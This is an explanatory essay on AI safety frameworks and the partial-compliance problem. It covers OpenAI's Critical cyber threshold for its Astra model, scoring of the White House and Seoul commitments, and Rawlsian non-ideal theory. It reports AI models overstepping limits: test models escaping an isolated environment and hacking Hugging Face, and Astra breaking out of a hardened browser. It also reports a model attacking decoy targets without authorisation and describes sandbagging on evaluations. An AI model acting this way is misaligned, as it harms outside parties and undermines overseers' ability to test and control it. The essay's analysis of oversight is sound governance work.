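# Designing AI safety frameworks for developers, evaluators and deployers who may not keep their commitments

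## What safety frameworks promise, whom they bind and how commitments fail

An AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that trains AI models sets out which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Frameworks mostly cover catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published early frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now require the largest developers to publish and follow one. Either way, a framework lowers risk only as far as the company follows it, and commercial pressure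 may lead a company to break its commitments.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) divides a typical framework into four parts. The first sets out how a model could lead to catastrophe and what level of risk would be unacceptable. The second explains how the company will assess a model's capabilities, the third which safety measures go with each level of capability, and the fourth how the company will make sure its staff follow the policy. If-then commitments link the assessments to the safety measures. In the general form given in the Carnegie Endowment's primer, the company promises that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y will be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development until they are.

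### One commitment, from test to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a commitment of this kind about cyberattacks, with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership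 accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI had to apply this clause in August 2026. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model then in development, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had rated a model Critical.

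Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes attacks for known flaws. The perfect score could have come from answers leaked into the training data rather than skill, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

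Once the condition in its commitment was met, OpenAI had to provide the corresponding safeguards. It considered two routes to harm: a malicious user, and the model acting without authorisation. It trained Astra to refuse malicious requests and added automatic classifiers as a further layer behind the refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used decoy targets to test whether the models would act without authorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI then planned a general release in which only a small group of testers would at first get the advanced cyber capabilities.

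This depends on three parties doing their part. The developer, the company that trains the model, must test it seriously, hold it back until the safeguards are ready and report the results truthfully. The evaluator, a person or body that tests the model or checks the developer's practices, must use tests hard enough to find the capability and be willing to report unwelcome results. OpenAI did much of this work on Astra itself, and said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would also test the model. The deployer is any organisation that puts a model to use, whether or not it trained the model. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model with a Critical rating, to vetted customers for authorised security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Since that release, the safeguard has depended partly on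 how those customers behave. OpenAI is also a deployer, because its employees use its models for practical work.

The test results for Astra are OpenAI's own figures. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who carry out a framework and almost everyone else, including customers, governments and even the company's own board. Verification means gathering evidence, independent of a party's own word, on whether it kept its commitments. Enforcement is what happens to a party once others have found that it did not comply, such as a fine, a court order, or the loss of a contract or of access to a model. Verification alone may produce only an embarrassing report, while enforcement without verification reaches only the parties whose breaches happen to come to light.

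### Where the obligation comes from

The same promise can bind a company in four ways, which differ in who can change the promise and who can act when the company breaks it.

| Source | Example | Who can change it | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company alone | The company's leadership and board; outsiders mainly through publicity |
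| Pledge made with others | The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul commitments | The signatories, any of which can also walk away | The other signatories and the public, without legal force |
| Contract | Terms on which a customer gets a restricted model | The parties to it, by agreement | The other party, in court or by cutting off access |
| Law | California's SB 53 | The legislature | A public authority |

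In practice these sources overlap. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, which turns company policy into a legal duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as one in which companies design their own practices and government bodies check their claims. To meet SB 53 and European rules, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May, the Frontier Governance Framework. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, so it now has two frameworks with different legal standing.

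General law can also apply to voluntary statements. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI under a statute against unfair or fraudulent business practices (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the state wins on its claim that OpenAI misled the public, companies will face legal risk for what they say about their safeguards, even when no AI statute required the statement.

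### How commitments fail

The clearest failure is open breach, where a party does not do what the text requires. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.6 and Astra without assigning any tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and pointed to the Preparedness Framework, under which it had evaluated both models. The Midas Project objects that this older framework has no assessment for loss of control. The dispute is now partly about how the two frameworks relate.

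A party can also keep to the wording of a commitment but choose the interpretation that restricts it least. The Critical clause leaves room for this. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development", but the company's announcement of 7 August covered only the Astra work that fell below its new security bar, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the requirement as one to slow development. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet found the threshold crossed, and that the halt ends once it has specified adequate controls. That interpretation may well be right, but OpenAI chose it and benefits from it, and the framework gives outsiders no say in the decision.

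Delay is easy to spot when a commitment has a deadline. By the Carnegie Endowment's count, sixteen companies promised in 2024 to publish frameworks by February 2025. Only twelve companies had one that May, so at least four were late. The failure is harder to identify when there is no deadline. AI companies have often disclosed breakouts by their agents weeks or months after the event, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

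Some parties get rules weakened before the rules bind them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell (2025) also reports, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for the law's whistleblower protections.

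Inability is different because the party may be trying to keep its commitment. In mid-2024 nobody knew how to make a language model refuse harmful requests reliably without making it refuse nearly everything, and Astra's 91.5 percent two years later is still some way from certainty. A company may therefore promise a safeguard that it then can't build. Under the fallback in the Carnegie Endowment's primer, a developer that can't put the mitigations in place does not deploy the model or even store it. If a commitment includes this fallback, a company that can't build the safeguard has to give up the product, but it is in breach only if it goes ahead anyway.

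False reporting hides all the other failures. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight during testing while it "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. No court has tested the claim. OpenAI answers that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and faces a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Ignoring the signs and then vouching for the controls would be false reporting, while missing them would mean the company could not monitor its own systems. An outsider cannot tell which happened without the internal records.

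Evaluators can fail by testing inadequately or by reporting leniently, and inadequate testing is probably harder to notice. A model that looks harmless may show a dangerous capability once someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. It may also "sandbag", meaning that it performs differently under test than in real use. For sandbagging, OpenAI's framework prescribes either a test method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. An evaluator who skips such steps can declare in good faith that a model is below the threshold, so the response the developer promised is never triggered. Leniency is less innocent, as when a reviewer who depends on the developer for fees and access finds a serious gap and reports it as minor. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security, which may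 leave outsiders worse informed than no review would.

Deployers who ignore the restrictions on use can make a safeguard fail even when the developer has kept its promise. Suppose a security firm obtains GPT-6 Cyber for authorised testing, then uses it on the network of a company that never agreed. Or suppose the firm uses Astra, whose monitor may pause a suspicious task and ask the user to review it, and tells its staff to approve every request. The firm may be tempted to do this because the safeguards can flag and stop legitimate work, as OpenAI warned in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

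### Weak commitments and changed ones

A company can also keep its promises and still leave the danger in place because it promised too little. Alaga and colleagues ask separately whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it and whether the company will follow it. Homewood and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of outside review. A compliance review checks whether the company follows its framework, and an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and how the company applies it are good enough for the risk.

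The Critical clause is open to criticism on the second count. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. A duty to halt until the company specifies safeguards is only as strong as those safeguards. Laws can be weak in the same way. According to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, so full compliance would not necessarily have prevented it.

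Breach and weakness need different remedies. When a company breaks an adequate rule, the remedy is to detect the breach sooner and penalize it more heavily, because the company could ignore a stricter rule too. If the rule is weak and the company complies with it, someone has to rewrite the rule, since closer inspection would only confirm compliance. The remedies can also conflict. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune of the California law that "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If companies write the rules and the state punishes breaches, heavier penalties give companies a reason to promise less.

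A company that wrote its own safety policy can normally rewrite it, and it breaks no commitment if it follows the new text. There is good reason to allow this, because a ban on changes would lock in early mistakes. The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes work on if-then commitments as experimentation and predicts that many current tests and safeguards will look ill-conceived within a year or two. Some revisions add duties. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post updated in April 2026, announced an additional "tracked" capability level in certain domains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must now pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release.

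A revision can have the same effect as a breach. Suppose a framework requires a halt at some capability, the company replaces "halt" with "apply additional monitoring" in June, and a model reaches that capability in July. Development continues as it would have if the company had broken the old rule, but no reviewer can report a violation and no regulator who enforces the company's own text can penalise one. The timing of a revision is one clue to its purpose. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), eleven days after it announced that Astra might have reached the top threshold. A company may rewrite its rules at such a moment because it has learned what they need to contain or because the old ones have begun to constrain it. Only a comparison of the old and new texts can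 show which, and a count of breaches would record full compliance in either case.

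## Measuring how far developers keep their commitments

Before writing new rules, a designer needs to estimate how well companies have kept their existing commitments. One figure per company isn't enough, because a company may publish thorough test reports and still neglect its security. The designer therefore splits each commitment into actions that an outsider could in principle confirm, looks for evidence of each action at each company, and marks it as done, not done or not observable.

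In 2023, companies promised the White House, among other things, that they would protect model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. To keep this promise, a company must store the weights in a secure environment, run a programme to detect insider threats, and limit access to staff who need it for their jobs. A company can describe its secure environment in general terms without much risk, but only internal logs show who really has access. An outsider who finds no information about access should mark that action as not observable, because marking it as not done would treat the company's silence as a breach.

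### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories in roughly this way, but with two marks instead of three. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each a word-for-word excerpt from the text. They then searched for what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the excerpt required, and 0 if the documents fell short or the search found none.

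Two team members independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as "protecting children". The team gave credit for any constructive step, even where the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for its partnerships with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

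The mean score was 53.3 percent and the median 50 percent. Companies signed in three groups, and their scores differ widely.

| Signed | Companies and scores (percent) | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, Amazon 66.7, Meta 66.7, Inflection 36.7 | 69.0 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3, Nvidia 50.0, Salesforce 50.0, Palantir 46.7, Cohere 43.3, Scale AI 40.0, Adobe 36.7, Stability AI 36.7 | 44.6 |
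| July 2024 | Apple 13.3 | 13.3 |

The study's text lists Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7 percent each, but the table above uses the study's indicator-level scores because only those reproduce the reported means.

The first group scored 24 points higher than the second. Both had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the gap and suggest that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Scores differ more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, than by date of signing. The Forum's six members scored 74.4 percent on average, and the other ten companies 40.7 percent. Inflection was the only company in the first group outside the Forum, and it scored below the second group's mean. Early signing by itself may therefore predict rather little, though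 one company isn't enough to settle the matter. Membership also earned some companies credit directly, since one indicator concerns forums that share information on risks, but that indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points and explains little of the gap between members and non-members.

The scores vary even more between commitments than between the two main signing groups.

| Commitment | Mean score (percent) |
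|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of AI-generated content | 92 |
| Public reporting on models | 64 |
| Research on societal risks | 55 |
| Sharing information on risks | 53 |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find dangers) | 35 |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34 |
| Security of model weights | 23 |

The figure for watermarking is inflated. Only eight of the companies made models that produce audio or images, and the others mostly received the points because they had nothing to watermark. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarking, so a company with only text models could gain 13 percentage points this way. If such a company scored 13 out of 30, excluding those indicators would lower its score from 43 to 35 percent. A designer who reuses the rubric should add a "not applicable" mark.

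The study gives two different averages for weight security. The abstract has 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero, while the results section has 22.9 percent. Palantir accounts for the whole difference. The average is 22.9 percent if Palantir meets all three indicators, as it does in the detailed scores, and 17 percent if it scores zero. Weight security ranks last on either figure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company would weaken its security by publishing everything about it. They also point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

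The overall mean of 53 percent is a poor forecast of compliance with any particular new rule. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing non-public information with the government, by agreeing to give a government institute access to their models. A designer planning an expensive duty with no commercial benefit should look at the results for similar duties and expect compliance below the average.

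### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. MLex (2025) reports that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the deadline. This brought the total to twenty.

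Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with twelve companies that have done so:

- Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, G42 and Naver, which signed in Seoul
- Magic and Nvidia, which signed in February 2025

Ten of the original sixteen therefore published a framework. Six of the twenty had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. All twelve frameworks existed by March 2025, when METR (2025) compared them, although xAI's was still a draft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed twelve in December, so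 companies that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks had not caught up by the end of the year.

A company can have a framework that leaves out much of what it promised. The Midas Project reviewed the signatories nine days after the deadline and found that most, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully met their commitments, according to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a release in the Journal of Cyber Policy.

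In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the twelve texts in more detail. Their organisation, the nonprofit SaferAI, derived 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

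Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve adopted on each criterion would score 54 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. That result matters most for the Seoul commitments, because the promise to hold back a dangerous model depends on a threshold that someone can apply. The other scores are harder to read as a record of compliance, since the companies never promised to meet nuclear power's standards. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

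The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, the first from February 2026 and the latest numbered 3.4.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the newest record of the Seoul commitments, covering nine large developers up to June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, and it publishes the Index twice a year. Seven of the nine developers had signed the commitments. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework sixteen months after the deadline. The Index lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still working on it. For Anthropic, it cites the company's own answer to a survey as the basis. Nobody outside the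 companies has confirmed the most important part of the promise, that they would stop if they could not control a risk.

### The AI Safety Index

The Index covers much more than the Seoul commitments. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. It used public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the areas they knew, each deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six area scores.

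| Company | Overall grade | Score | Winter 2025 grade | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | none | F |

The grades reflect the experts' judgment of how responsibly a company behaves, and keeping promises is only part of that. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another records whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could do neither without breaking a commitment. A designer therefore can't tell from a C+ what share of its commitments a company kept.

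However, this breadth lets experts mark a company down for weakening a promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached certain danger thresholds. A rubric that compares a company's conduct with the current text of its commitments would miss these changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

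Comparing editions requires more caution. The July edition had two new indicators and one new expert, and for the first time xAI did not return the survey, which may partly explain its fall from D to F. The experts also criticized xAI for problems that don't depend on the survey, such as having no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions.

Rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind because they scored only the frameworks, and Meta's contained more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch also counted other safety practices, and gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. An average of such scores would have no clear meaning.

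### From disclosure to compliance

Wang and colleagues measured what companies disclose, and the other two assessments also depend heavily on disclosure. A scorer can therefore count a failure when a company kept a promise but published nothing about it, or a success when a company claimed to have done something it hadn't. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

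Suppose a company has 30 duties and a scorer finds public evidence that it has carried out 21 of them, a score of 70 percent. The real rate excludes any false claims among the 21 and includes any of the other nine duties that the company fulfils without publishing evidence. If *s* is the score, *f* the share of claims that are false and *u* the share of the remaining duties that the company fulfils, real compliance is *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*u*.

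| Company | False claims (of 21) | Fulfilled without disclosure (of 9) | Real compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent but secretive | 0 | 8 | 29 of 30, or 97 percent |
| Errors cancel out | 3 | 3 | 21 of 30, or 70 percent |
| Good at publicity | 9 | 0 | 12 of 30, or 40 percent |

All three companies get the same score. Without evidence about *f* and *u*, the real figure could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

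Scoring developers on their public statements could plausibly credit them for commitments they don't keep and miss compliance they don't disclose. Stelling and colleagues scored xAI's framework at face value, including a commitment to share evaluation results, yet xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Anyone scoring public statements would also have credited OpenAI for its assurances about its controls during testing, which California now disputes in court. Undisclosed compliance is harder to document, but it is most likely in security, where companies have good reason not to disclose their measures.

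A company's silence is therefore stronger evidence of failure for some duties than for others. A reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that offers one will nearly always announce it. An insider-threat programme, which is meant to detect disloyal employees, can work without publicity. Suppose a designer starts by assuming a 50 percent chance that a company has each measure, and that companies without a measure never claim to have it. Suppose also that 90 percent of companies with a reward scheme publish it, but only 20 percent of those with an insider-threat programme do. If the company has published nothing, the chance that it has a reward scheme falls to 9 percent, while the chance that it has an insider-threat programme falls only to 44 percent. These publication rates are invented, but the White House study's low score for rewards is probably better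 evidence of failure than its even lower score for weight security.

Each end of the range needs different evidence. To raise the lower end, someone has to check the company's claims. Suppose an auditor picks ten of the 21 claims at random and confirms them all. If five were false, a sample of ten would miss all five only about 2 percent of the time. So probably no more than four claims are false, which puts real compliance at 17 or more of the 30 duties, or at least 57 percent. To lower the upper end, the auditor has to examine the nine duties on which the company published nothing. If the company fulfils three of them, real compliance is between 20 and 24 of the 30 duties, or between 67 and 80 percent.

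A compliance review with inside access can supply both kinds of evidence, and the reviewer can publish a verdict on security without publishing the details. Without such a review, a designer can use evidence the company does not control, such as outside tests, staff accounts, and internal documents that emerge in court. A company's statements against its own interest are also more credible than its boasts. For example, in reply to a survey question that the Future of Life Institute used to assess incident reporting, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any external body.

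Companies could make the remaining public evidence easier to use. Wang and colleagues recommend that others follow Anthropic, which has a web page listing its voluntary commitments and what it has done to meet each one. They also propose that signatories report on every commitment after six months and say what they changed because of it. Knowing what changed would help people predict the effect of a new rule. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they might well have done so without a promise to the White House, and only a record of their practice before they signed could show whether the commitment made a difference.

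## Choosing between a standard for full compliance and one for partial compliance

After the White House and Seoul commitments, a designer has to expect that some developers will break the next rule too. The designer can ask what developers should do if all of them comply, or what each should do given that some won't. The answers may differ, because a pause that would remove a danger if every developer joined can increase the danger if only one does.

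### Strict and partial compliance

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) addresses these two questions with separate theories. Strict compliance theory assumes that everyone does their part in upholding just institutions, and works out the principles for such a society. Partial compliance theory covers how to deal with injustice, including such topics as punishment, just war, civil disobedience and compensation. Rawls concedes that these are "the pressing and urgent matters" but starts with strict compliance because he believes it is the only basis for understanding them systematically.

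In ideal theory, Rawls assumes strict compliance. He also assumes, as Valentini explains in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012), that society is developed enough, economically and socially, to achieve justice. Non-ideal theory applies when either assumption fails. Rawls divided it into two parts, one for adjusting principles to natural limits and historical accidents and the other for responding to injustice, which he thought was a very different problem.

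Valentini points out that philosophers also use "ideal" for theories that ignore what is feasible, and for theories that describe a long-term goal rather than the next step. Someone who calls a proposed safety rule idealistic may therefore mean that developers will choose not to follow it, that they can't follow it, or that it leaves out the first steps.

A. John Simmons complained in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that Rawls scholars treated the distinction as uncontroversial. According to *First steps toward a nonideal theory of justice* (2014), he then separated deliberate from unfortunate failures by institutions, individuals and whole societies. His categories apply fairly easily to AI if companies take the place of individuals.

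| Who falls short | Deliberate failure | Unfortunate failure |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Legislators exempt a favoured company from a safety law | A regulator has nobody who can test a model |
| A company | A developer skips a test to release sooner | A developer tries to build a safeguard and fails |
| A whole society | A government shelters developers that ignore an agreement it signed | A government lacks the money to inspect its developers |

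A fine may deter a developer from skipping a required test, but a developer that can't build a required safeguard needs time or technical help while it holds the model back. Unwillingness and inability aren't always separate. For example, a developer may be unable to build a safeguard because it dismissed its safety team a few months earlier.

### The second best

If some developers won't comply, getting as close to full compliance as possible, with every willing developer following the rule as written, may not be the best approach. The theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, explains why. If the best outcome requires several conditions to hold together and one of them can't, satisfying the others may no longer be the best course, and someone has to work out again what is.

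In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate the point with a medical case from the philosopher David Estlund. Pill A cures a patient's pain but causes nausea that is worse than the pain, and pill B stops the nausea. The patient should take both. If pill B runs out, taking pill A alone is closer to the original prescription than taking nothing, but it leaves the patient worse off.

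This happens because the value of one measure depends on the others. Let *W*(*x*, *y*) be the value of the outcome of two choices, *x* and *y*, and let *x*\* and *y*\* be the best pair. If *x* is stuck at some other level *x*₀, the best remaining choice is the *y* that maximises *W*(*x*₀, *y*). That is still *y*\* if *W* is the sum of one part that depends only on *x* and another that depends only on *y*. If the two choices interact, it will usually be a different *y*.

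The effect of a pause can depend on what competitors do. Suppose three developers account for all use of frontier AI (the most advanced models). One is careful, has 40 percent of the use and creates a risk of 1 per unit of use. The other two are careless, with 30 percent each and a risk of 3 per unit. Total risk is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. If all three pause, it falls to zero.

If the careful developer pauses alone, some of its users will give up frontier AI and the rest will move to the careless developers. If *m* is the share who move, total risk is 1.8 + 1.2*m*, which is below 2.2 only if *m* is less than one third.

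| Who pauses | Users who move to another developer | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 2.2 |
| All three | – | 0 |
| The careful developer | None | 1.8 |
| The careful developer | One third | 2.2 |
| The careful developer | All | 3.0 |
| Both careless developers | All, to the careful one | 1.0 |

The threshold of one third is the careful developer's risk per unit divided by its rivals'. In this example, the safer the developer is compared with its rivals, the weaker its case for pausing alone. If it were ten times as safe, the pause would help only if fewer than 10 percent of its users moved to them. The developer's market share affects the size of the pause's effect, but not whether the pause helps or harms.

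By contrast, a pause by one careless developer does not raise total risk. Total risk stays at 2.2 if all its users move to the other careless developer, and falls with every user who chooses the careful developer or stops altogether. Partial coalitions also do better than a lone pause. If the careful developer and one careless developer pause together, total risk falls as long as fewer than about 62 percent of their users move to the third developer.

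The careful developer also has options besides pausing and carrying on as before. If it could halve its own risk without losing users, total risk would be 2.0. That is better than pausing alone if a pause would lead more than one sixth of its users to move.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that risk grows in proportion to use and that a user who moves takes on the new developer's risk in full. But an office worker who uses a model to summarise meetings may be harmless with any developer. The results also depend on rivals having enough computing capacity for the newcomers, on the rivals' safeguards getting neither better nor worse as they grow, and on somebody knowing in advance how many users will move. The developer will usually have the best data on how many will move, but it has an interest in a high estimate, which lets it keep selling.

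The example also counts only the risk from customers' use, but models can cause harm during testing too, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face. A pause in development would remove that risk wherever the customers went. The example leaves out other effects as well. If only the careful developer's model has a dangerous capability, its users can't get that capability elsewhere until a rival catches up. A pause might also persuade a legislature to act, or it might cost the careful developer the income that pays for its safety research. Some of these omissions favour a lone pause and others count against it, so the one-third figure can't settle a real case.

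### What compliers owe when others default

The calculation treats all risk alike, whoever creates it, and many moral philosophers would object to that. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, Liam Murphy holds that each person has an individual duty not to harm others, whereas duties to help belong to a group, and each member owes only a fair share. A developer that accepts the duty not to harm can't easily defend a harmful release by arguing that a rival's model would do more harm. An act-consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, could accept that defence.

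Compliers' obligations are less obvious when the duty is to help. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a case from the philosopher Peter Singer in which ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults stand on the shore, each able to save all ten. Nine adults walk away. On one view, the remaining adult must save all ten children, whatever the reason for the others' absence. The duty would be the same if a fallen tree had kept them from the shore.

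Murphy and David Miller hold instead that people who comply owe only their own fair share. Miller argues that the people who left, unlike a tree, are responsible for what they failed to do, and that it would be wrong to shift their share onto someone else. Neither would simply let the children drown. Murphy allows that his principle may not cover some special emergencies, and Miller recognises a humanitarian duty that is not a duty of justice.

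Kugelberg and Stemplowska have two objections to Murphy. First, he has to count the group at some moment to fix each person's share, and any choice of moment is arbitrary if people arrive one by one. Second, if one adult has already saved all ten children, the others plainly don't have to save one each, so what a person owes does depend on what others do. The natural alternative is to recalculate the shares after each default. If five adults leave, the other five then owe two rescues each. That is unfair to those who stayed, but Kugelberg and Stemplowska think we may have to accept such unfairness when some people don't comply.

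Whether a developer should do more than its share when others default depends a lot on the cost. Suppose ten developers agree to warn the owners of software in which their models find serious flaws. Each is responsible for a tenth of the warnings, but nine default. The tenth developer should probably send the other warnings too if it can do so at little expense, but the case for sending them is much weaker if it would have to spend half its research budget.

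Valentini doubts that a single principle covers every situation. A very wealthy woman who could lift many more people out of poverty by giving more than her fair share probably ought to do so. A campaigner who already spends five hours a week on political reform may owe no more, because the campaign needs more people rather than longer hours from the same people. A man may not have to protest at all if protesting alone would not free a prisoner and would bring hostility on himself. A developer that pauses alone is in a similar position if most of its users would move to competitors, except that its pause could also make matters worse.

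Valentini tentatively suggests that when others default, compliers should do what is reasonably within their power. This is sensible but too vague for a written commitment, since a developer could call almost any extra burden unreasonable. The agreement can specify how each party's share of the work changes when another defaults, cap the extra burden, and require defaulters to reimburse whoever did their work.

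### The objection that concessions excuse wrongdoing

If a designer adjusts a rule because some parties are expected to break it, the adjustment may look like permission to break it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar objection to Rawls, who allows skilled workers to earn more if the higher pay is necessary to get them to do work that benefits the worst off. Cohen argued that if the workers could do the same jobs for ordinary pay but refuse to, the higher pay is necessary from their employer's standpoint but not from their own. Kugelberg and Stemplowska liken such workers to kidnappers who demand a ransom. The victim's family may be right to pay, but the kidnapper can't use that to justify the demand.

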